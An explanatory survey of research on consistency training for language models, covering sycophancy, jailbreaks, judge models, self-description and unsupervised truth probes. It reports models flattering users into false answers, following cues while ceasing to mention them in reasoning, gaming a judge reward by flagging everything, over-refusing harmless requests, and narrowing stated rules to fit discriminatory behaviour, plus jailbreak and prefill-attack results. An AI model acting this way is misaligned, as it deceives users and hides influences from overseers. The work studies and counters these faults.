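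Akyürek and colleagues give a condition under which training a model on its own output improves its answers. Suppose the seed answers behind a question are correct with probability at least p. Training helps if seeing a correct seed raises the model's chance of answering that question correctly by a factor of more than 1/p. With p at 0.8, a correct seed would have to raise a 60% chance to more than 75%. The proof covers a simplified version of the method that doesn't check for consistency, so the improvement it guarantees comes from mostly correct seeds, not from enforcing consistency. The condition is much harder to meet on subjects where the model is usually wrong.

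Deductive closure training also taught the model some facts in reverse. A model trained on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't correctly answer who Karen Lawrence's child is. The model answered 2.2% of these reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after deductive closure training, while its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two other sets of facts, accuracy on the reversed questions reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

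### Training a model to agree with its own checks

A model can also contradict itself by giving an answer and then rejecting it. In 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) called the model a generator when it answers a question and a validator when it judges an answer, and measured how often the two agree.

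A validator that approved every answer would always agree with the generator. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ask the generator for wrong answers as well as right ones, or have the validator choose between two options in random order, so that a validator that always gives the same response scores about 50%. Averaged over tasks such as arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style, GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker model, in 59.9%.

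To improve Alpaca-30B, Li and colleagues collected its answers as generator and as validator, kept only the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then used the improved model to produce additional consistent pairs and fine-tuned the original model again on the larger set. People supplied no correct answers at any step. Consistency rose from 60% to about 93%, the quality of the generator's answers rose by roughly 15%, and the validator's accuracy rose by about 6%. Consistency also improved on writing styles that were not in the training data.

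The filter can improve accuracy only if the validator approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose the generator is right 70% of the time, and the validator approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the filter keeps 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 90% of the training data is correct. If the validator makes the same mistakes as the generator and approves 80% of the wrong answers too, the filter keeps 56 right and 24 wrong. The training data is then 70% correct, the same as without the filter. Shared mistakes are likely on some subjects because one model plays both roles.

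More recent work trains the generator to follow the validator on tasks where the validator is more reliable. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argue that earlier methods misinterpret the generator's probabilities. A model asked for a noble gas will answer "helium" far more often than "oganesson" because helium is a more common word, although both answers are correct. Training the generator's probabilities for the two answers to match the validator, which approves both equally, would penalise a harmless preference.

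Their method, FLORA, corrects for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. The corrected score is

score = ln(probability when asked for a right answer) − ln(probability when asked for a wrong answer)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked to name a noble gas gives helium a probability of 0.5, oganesson 0.001 and nitrogen, which is not a noble gas, 0.02. Asked to name something that is not a noble gas, it gives them 0.01, 0.00002 and 0.1 respectively. The raw probabilities for the first question rank nitrogen above oganesson. Dividing each element's first probability by its second gives 50 for both helium and oganesson and 0.2 for nitrogen, so the corrected score ranks the two noble gases equally and well above nitrogen.

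FLORA trains the model so that these scores rank answers in the same order as the validator does. Where labels are available, it drops any pair in which the validator's preference would raise a wrong answer or lower a right one. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on instruction following, coding and classification. They report that the correlation between generator and validator improved by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. The generator also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC by up to 7.3 points, and the validator got no worse.

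### Rewarding consistency in judges that apply many rules

The methods above train on fixed examples or penalties. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each, so the developer needs a way to score consistency but doesn't need examples of consistent reasoning. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to judge models, which developers use to decide whether an AI's reply breaks a set of rules, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026).

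Their 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A reply that breaks any rule breaks the set, so a consistent judge should find a violation of the whole set exactly when it finds a violation of at least one rule judged alone. Judges may also answer "unsure", which counts if no rule gets a "yes". In one scenario, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all the rules.

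Six recent judge models were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30% of scenarios with two rules and on 40 to 80% with all 57. Nearly all the changes were towards leniency, and judges often failed to enforce a rule alongside others when they had enforced it on its own. But when Liao and colleagues had a judge list its verdict on every rule within a single reply, its overall verdict almost always matched the list. Nearly all the contradictions were between separate conversations, so an overseer who asked for all the verdicts at once would have missed them.

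Instructing the judges to go through every rule lowered inconsistency from 62.8% to 47.2% for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it from 44.2% to 50.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of consistent reasoning worked poorly in preliminary experiments. Consistent examples were hard to collect because the models produced so few, and the trained models generalised badly to new scenarios.

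Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Before training, they had the model judge each rule separately, twice, and recorded its verdicts. During training, the model judged the whole set of rules eight times per scenario, and each verdict earned a reward equal to the estimated probability that it matched the one implied by the separate verdicts. Smaller rewards encouraged a complete list of verdicts and an overall verdict that agreed with the list. A penalty discouraged the model from changing how it judged single rules.

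Training reduced inconsistency on 500 new scenarios from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set of rules but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so its answers moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and its analysis of individual rules appeared more careful.

The same training also substantially reduced inconsistency in the smaller Qwen3-8B, but the model now answered "yes, this breaks the rules" to almost every scenario. The reward encourages this because a "yes" on any one of 57 rules makes "yes" the target for the whole set. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 5% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one rule in about 95% of harmless scenarios. A model that always answered "yes" would then earn nearly the full reward.

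The study has no accuracy figures because the rules come without an answer key. Gemma's single-rule verdicts may be stricter than intended. If so, the training made its overall verdicts match those mistakes. Liao and colleagues say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the overall ones would be equally valid, and that developers should choose between the two explicitly.

Some of the inconsistency came from the rules themselves. Liao and colleagues had a language model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguities, which led it to add statements about which rules take priority. With the judge unchanged, the two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios newly consistent, and made 4% newly inconsistent.

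## Training for the same behaviour across prompts

Consistency can mean that a model's answers to different questions obey logical constraints, or that it answers the same question the same way in different prompts. If a user asks for the sum of 2 and 2 and adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?", the extra sentence doesn't change the sum. A model that switches to A because of it has followed an irrelevant cue. This fault is called sycophancy when the cue is the user's opinion.

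Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness. A model may refuse a plain request for help building a bomb, then comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one.

A model can have one kind of consistency without the other. It could ignore every cue and still answer in every conversation that robins have no wings. It could also follow every logical rule within each conversation while adopting whatever opinions the user brings. Training against cues is simpler in one respect, because the target is always the answer to the clean prompt, which has no cue, so the developer doesn't have to work out which of two conflicting answers to change. The developer doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct, but if it is wrong, the training will spread the mistake to prompts with cues.

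### Copying the response to the clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses ordinary fine-tuning to make a model respond the same way when a biasing cue is added to the prompt. The developer collects the model's responses to prompts without a cue, adds a cue to each prompt, and trains the model to produce the original response word for word. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of cue in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training against one kind also reduced biased reasoning on the other eight, without using correct answers as labels.

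The method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, some models favour an answer because of its position in a list, and every list has an order.

Because the target responses come from the model itself, they match its current abilities and the developer's current guidelines. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with reusing responses from older models. It also introduces activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal states instead of its words.

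### Matching internal states

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or word fragment). ACT trains the model so that its activations on the prompt with the cue are close to the original model's activations on the clean prompt. The penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers and tokens.

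Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations would help. They copied the activations from clean prompts into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the same questions with a cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at only one layer gave 65%, which suggests the cue affects the answer through many layers.

Training on every token made the model behave erratically, so ACT makes its comparison only over the text that both prompts share at the end. It uses no responses.

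The main test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. For the jailbreak copies, they used only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, since otherwise the training could have made the model consistently unsafe. The table's first two columns come from the sycophancy copies and the last two from the jailbreak copies.

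| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Older models' responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

Gemini was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, which left little room to improve, and ACT's gain is within the margin of error. The effect was clearer on Gemma 3 27B, which went from avoiding 67.8% of wrong suggestions to avoiding 80.1% with ACT and 79.5% with BCT. Old responses did the most harm in the sycophancy test, where they came from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

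BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of 105 harmless requests. All 105 resemble jailbreaks, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

The two methods change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its responses to the two versions of a prompt became more alike, but its activations on them moved further apart. Similar responses are therefore poor evidence that the cue no longer affects the model internally.

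Neither method works best against every fault. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two variants that match other internal quantities, including the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The variants did about as well as earlier methods against sycophancy and jailbreaks. In the paper's tests of prefill attacks, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, BCT worked well, while the methods that match internal states either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour too.

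### Scoring the model's own responses

BCT shows the model good responses but never corrects the ones it would actually have written. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their method, published in May 2026, the model writes its own response to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores every token:

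score = ln(probability with the cue) − ln(probability without the cue)

Suppose the model sees a user insist on answer C and gives C a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.05. The score is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes C less likely. If the model gives D a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.9, the score is about −1.1, and training makes D more likely. The average score over the model's own responses is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model writes new responses at every step, so training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

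Han and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with cues suggesting each of the wrong answers in turn. The table shows how often a model chose the suggested wrong answer. Here, supervised fine-tuning means BCT.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
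| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

The cue doesn't cause all of these choices, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer on the clean prompt. Subtracting the clean-prompt rate leaves an average effect of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 after on-policy training. On-policy training therefore removed about three quarters of the cue's effect, although it only halved the overall rate.

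One of the responses shows how sycophancy can amount to lying. A user asked which factor increases the risk of lung cancer and cited "a leading expert" in favour of saturated fat. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B cited a study implicating high-dose beta-carotene supplements and identified the supplements as the scientifically supported answer, but then chose saturated fat because of the expert. The model did this before training and after supervised fine-tuning, but not after on-policy training. The answer would count as a lie by the definition used here, and the written reasoning reveals it.

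For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests. Both methods cut the success rate of a fixed set of new jailbreaks from 32–38% to 0–4%. The methods differed when the attacker could adapt. To test this, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to break each defended model, then allowed it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no training | BCT | On-policy training |
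|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BCT got a perfect score on gpt-oss-20b, but the model lost almost all of its other abilities. The next table shows how jailbreak training changed accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | No training | BCT | On-policy training |
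|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 3.5% means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. On-policy training preserved far more ability, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points on both tests, which is not "minimal degradation". All three models also became worse at following precise instructions.

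The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained their BCT models on the same 100 requests five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues trained theirs once on about a thousand examples, and those models kept most of their general knowledge.

The clean prompt can also contain more information than the other prompt. In a third experiment, only the frozen copy's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The aim was to train the model to bring up such facts unprompted. On new subjects, on-policy training did better than supervised fine-tuning for two of three models and about as well for the third.

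### When the cue still works but the model stops mentioning it

In the lung cancer example, an overseer could see from the reasoning that the user's remark had determined the answer. BCT could remove this kind of evidence. The target response comes from a prompt with no cue, so it never mentions one, and fine-tuning penalises any response that does. A model could learn to follow the user's opinion without mentioning it.

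*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens. It proposes an alternative called rate matching, which trains the model to choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and doesn't score the rest of the response.

Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong answer in 40% of its responses when the cue is present and in 5% when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns

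reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the rate with the cue (0.40), p_ref is the rate without it (0.05), and T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21. A response that doesn't follow it earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. As the two rates converge, both rewards shrink to zero. The model then learns from the rewards through GRPO, the same form of reinforcement learning that Liao and colleagues used on judge models.

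Two responses with the same final answer earn the same reward, whether or not they mention the cue (here, the user's opinion). But training can still penalise mentions indirectly if they are more common in responses that follow the cue. In an invented example, 40 of 100 responses follow the cue and 60 don't. If half of each group mentions the cue, the average reward for mentioning it is zero. If 35 of the 40 mention it but only 5 of the 60 do, responses that mention it earn −0.17 on average and the rest earn +0.11, so training would discourage mentions too. Imran and colleagues therefore present the method as removing the direct pressure to hide a cue, not as a guarantee.

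#### The experiment

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b against a single type of cue, a short argument for a wrong answer that the user presents as somebody else's. They tested the models on that cue and five others:

- a remark that the user leans towards a wrong answer
- an irrelevant fun fact about a wrong option
- a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply
- a black square that marks the correct option in every example but a wrong one in the test question
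- a series of examples with wrong answers

The training questions were fairly easy, while the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard collection on which neither model got more than about a quarter right.

For each question, the researchers compared one response with the cue and one without. They counted how often the cue switched the answer to the one it suggested and, only in those cases, how often the response mentioned the cue. This restriction matters because there is little reason to mention a cue that didn't affect the answer.

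| Measure | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Fell in both models, and by more | Fell in both models |
| Switches, average of the other cues | Fell in Llama only | Fell in both models |
| Mentions, trained cue | Fell in both models | Fell in gpt-oss-20b only |
| Mentions, average of the other cues | Fell in both models | Did not fall in Llama, rose in gpt-oss-20b |

After BCT, the models mentioned cues less often, even cues that had not appeared in training. BCT did not significantly reduce how often these new cues changed gpt-oss-20b's answers, and it even made the model more likely to stick with a planted earlier answer. Rate matching reduced the influence of new cues in both models without significantly reducing how often the models mentioned any of them.

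As a check, the researchers trained other copies on pairs of identical clean prompts. Those copies mentioned cues about as often as the original models, so the drop in mentions after BCT came from training the model to ignore the cue, not from fine-tuning in general.

Rate matching reduced mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b. Mentions also fell somewhat when Imran and colleagues trained on two types of cue instead of one, but much less than with BCT.

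#### How far the result goes

Some of the switches must be accidents. A model that is guessing at a hard question may give different answers to two prompts whatever they contain, and Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this from real influence. Accidental switches could also distort the count of mentions. If training removes much of a cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches will be accidental, and there is no particular reason for the model to mention the cue in those. Mentions would then fall without the model hiding anything. This explanation is less likely for gpt-oss-20b, because its average rate of switching on new cues hardly changed under BCT while its mentions fell.

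The researchers also defined a mention broadly. They included any text that would make no sense without the cue, so an overseer who didn't know what to look for would notice fewer mentions than they counted.

Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more compute. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions with 128 responses to each version, or 16,384 responses in all. For BCT they used 4,096 examples, half of which were general instructions included to preserve the model's other abilities.

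In principle, rate matching doesn't need a clean prompt. A developer could show the model the same options in several orders and train it to choose each option at its average rate across those orders. This would address position bias, which BCT can't. Imran and colleagues describe this version but test only the one with a clean prompt.

They did not test ACT or on-policy training either. On-policy training could create the same pressure as BCT, since the frozen copy is never given the cue and should assign a low probability to a sentence that mentions it. Han and colleagues did not measure mentions of the cue, but one of their examples shows that the training doesn't always remove them. A user asked gpt-oss-20b for its "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong answer, D, was correct. After on-policy training, the model mentioned the request in its reasoning, rejected D as wrong and chose the right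 answer.

### Matching a model's description to its behaviour

A model can also contradict itself by describing its behaviour wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B said it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, then complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to remove such mismatches. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when the description and the response agree.

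A developer can make a model's description of its behaviour agree with the behaviour itself by training either one to match the other. Pres and colleagues tested both methods, as well as a mixture.

#### Describing biased coins

In their first experiment, Pres and colleagues used descriptions that a formula could check. They invented 100 coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and fine-tuned Llama to write out sequences of flips for each named coin. They also taught the model to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but showed it only flips for the other 50.

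They then trained the model's descriptions of 40 of those coins, using its own flips as the evidence. For a sequence with h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earns

reward = (h ln p + t ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, its reward is −0.61 for stating a 0.7 probability of heads, −0.69 for stating 0.5 and −0.76 for stating 0.9. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads the model writes, and the true probability of heads doesn't affect it.

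Pres and colleagues used the remaining ten coins to test whether the skill carried over. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect descriptions and 0 for descriptions no better than giving the average for every coin. On these ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model taught the true probabilities of the other 90 coins did about equally well. The test was small, but the model had apparently learned something general about reporting its own behaviour.

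#### Describing when it refuses

In the other experiment, Llama wrote a rule in ordinary language, two or three sentences long, for each of several types of sensitive request, such as those involving privacy or dangerous activities. Eight copies of the same model, each prompted with a different moral outlook, then judged whether Llama's responses followed the rule. Their different outlooks make it harder for a vague rule to satisfy them all.

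To test the rules, Pres and colleagues gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules and others that it should answer. Before training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused. After training on descriptions, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of the requests it should have answered. Training the behaviour instead raised the refusal rate from 36% to only 62%.

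Training the behaviour, however, reduced failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, more than training descriptions did. It cut the failure rate from 15.0% to 0.5%, but also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1% to 10%. The mixture came close to the best result on both measures, with 91% of the auditor's expected refusals correct and a HarmBench failure rate of 3.5%.

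In another test, Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The accuracy with the rule can be calculated from the improvement scores that Pres and colleagues report.

| Training | Gemini's accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 71% |
| Descriptions | 73% | 95% |
| Behaviour | 79% | 72% |

The auditor predicted Llama's behaviour slightly less accurately with the original rules than with no rules. Training the behaviour made Llama easier to predict, but reading its rules still misled the auditor. Pres and colleagues think the rules were so vague that the training pushed the model towards general caution rather than anything the rules specified.

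#### Changing the rule to fit the behaviour

A description can become more accurate while the behaviour it describes stays bad. In one example, a user asked Llama to look through university applications and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". Llama's rule prohibited discriminatory content, but Llama offered to do the analysis. All eight judges found the response inconsistent with the rule.

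After training on behaviour, the model refused to read the applications, and the judges unanimously found it consistent. After training on descriptions, the judges again unanimously found it consistent, but the model was still willing to read the applications. Instead, its rule had changed to prohibit only extreme content, such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, and no longer covered discrimination.

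The narrower rule is better for an overseer in one way, because it no longer gives false reassurance. But an overseer can't tell from it that the model will screen applicants in this way, and there is no longer a contradiction that might have prompted someone to look.

The training can also produce descriptions that are true but useless. In early attempts, models often reported that they followed a principle such as "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues reduced this by asking for specific conditions and using several judges. A model that refuses everything and describes itself that way would also be consistent, so they rewarded models for engaging with requests that the rule allows.

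The method also depends on the model showing the behaviour during training that the rule should describe. Qwen3-8B complied with almost every training request, so a vague rule fitted its responses as well as a precise one. As a result, its descriptions became only slightly more informative. Pres and colleagues expect the training to miss rare behaviours for the same reason. A model that gave false answers only in unusual circumstances could get a high reward for a description that didn't mention those answers.

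## Why a consistent set of answers can be false

Training for consistency can make a model's answers agree with each other, but false answers can agree as well as true ones do. Most collections of questions have many consistent sets of answers, only one of which is entirely true.

### Counting the consistent sets

Suppose the constraints link only statements that mean the same thing or negate each other. "Monday's backup ran", "the backup ran on Monday" and "Monday's backup did not run" then form a group. Labelling any one of them true or false determines the other two labels, so the group has two consistent sets of labels, the correct one and the one with every label reversed.

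Statements about unrelated matters form separate groups, and a choice in one group doesn't affect the others. Each group can be labelled consistently in two ways, so k groups have 2ᵏ consistent sets of labels. Here are the eight sets for three groups, in a case where the backup ran, the server is in Ireland and the customer has paid the invoice.

| Did the backup run? | Is the server in Ireland? | Has the customer paid? | Groups labelled correctly |
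|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

All eight rows have a violation rate of zero. An overseer who finds the backup file can rule out the last four. This settles every statement about the backup, however many there are. Checking one statement about the server and one about the invoice then leaves only the first row, so the overseer needs one outside check per group. But if the overseer gets a check wrong in a group of fifty statements, all fifty labels will be wrong and still consistent with one another.

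One-way rules leave fewer possible sets of labels, though usually more than one. "Rex is a poodle" implies "Rex is a dog", which implies "Rex is a mammal", which implies "Rex is an animal". Of the sixteen ways to label these four statements true or false, five are consistent. If we confirm that Rex is a poodle, all four must be true, but confirming only that Rex is an animal doesn't settle any of the other three.

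A training method has to select one of these consistent sets of answers. The semantic loss, for example, mostly keeps the answers the model is more confident in. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency objective with one that scores individual answers against correct data, because consistency alone allows trivial solutions.

### Looking for truth inside the model

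In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped that consistency would be enough to locate a model's knowledge. They argued that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features inside a model are likely to satisfy. If so, one could search the model's activations for a feature that satisfies these rules and use it to identify the model's knowledge, even when its output is false.

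Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each yes-or-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups. They then train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" text and p₋ to the "No" text, the loss is

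loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. The second rewards confidence.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

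A probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything if there were no confidence term, or 0 for everything if there were no consistency term.

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so CCS can't determine which of its two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" output without labels. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. Reversing all three answers would make "A and B" true and A false, which is inconsistent because "A and B" can be true only if A is true.

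CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not mislead most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result made CCS look promising for catching lies, because the probe still found right answers that the model had stopped giving.

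### Other features have the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by outputting p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers yes. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question.

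Each question and its two completions form a separate group in the counting argument, so a thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers with zero loss. A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ for a question flips the probe's answer to it but doesn't change a symmetrical version of the loss.

These proofs don't show what CCS finds in practice. A probe can use only what is in the activations, and CCS would still work if truth were the most prominent feature there. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding competing features to the prompts. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews that each ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes had instead learned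 to identify the random word, some with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic version added a character called Alice, whose opinion of each review was random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered questions about companies wrongly and all others correctly. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so an overseer who trained only one could have got either kind.

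CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and uses no consistency rule. This suggests that the consistency term in CCS had little effect on its predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that more logical rules would not solve the problem. A language model has to predict text by people with many different views, so it probably represents what those people believe, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. The Alice experiments support this less directly than they seem to, because a probe could match Alice's stated opinion by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

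### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the label search that Wen and colleagues used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, adds something to logical consistency. It also measures how well a pre-trained model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

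where the setting α controls the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the first part mutual predictability. The rules behind the second are simple, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

One of their examples has four statements. Two say that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on software tests, again in both directions. These form two groups, so four sets of labels are consistent. With invented probabilities, and α set to 1, the scores might be:

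| More harmless | More harmless | Probability of each label given the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Correct code | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Lying | Cheating | 0.70 | −1.43 |
| Honesty | Cheating | 0.20 | −6.44 |
| Lying | Correct code | 0.20 | −6.44 |

The rules don't distinguish between the rows. The last two score poorly on predictability because they follow no single idea of harmlessness. The second row does follow one pattern, with every label reversed, and it scores lower only because the model assigns a higher probability to the usual meaning of "harmless".

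ICM can't try every combination of labels for thousands of statements, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, which lets it escape early mistakes, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

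Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from people or answer keys.

| Task | Answer key or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

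The Alpaca comparison uses labels from human annotators, and the other two use an answer key. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM was right about 80% of the time and people about 60%.

Logical consistency contributed less than the name of the method suggests. Removing the consistency rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without them almost always gave every statement the same label, so the rules were essential there, but mainly to prevent this. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the success comes from mutual predictability, which depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

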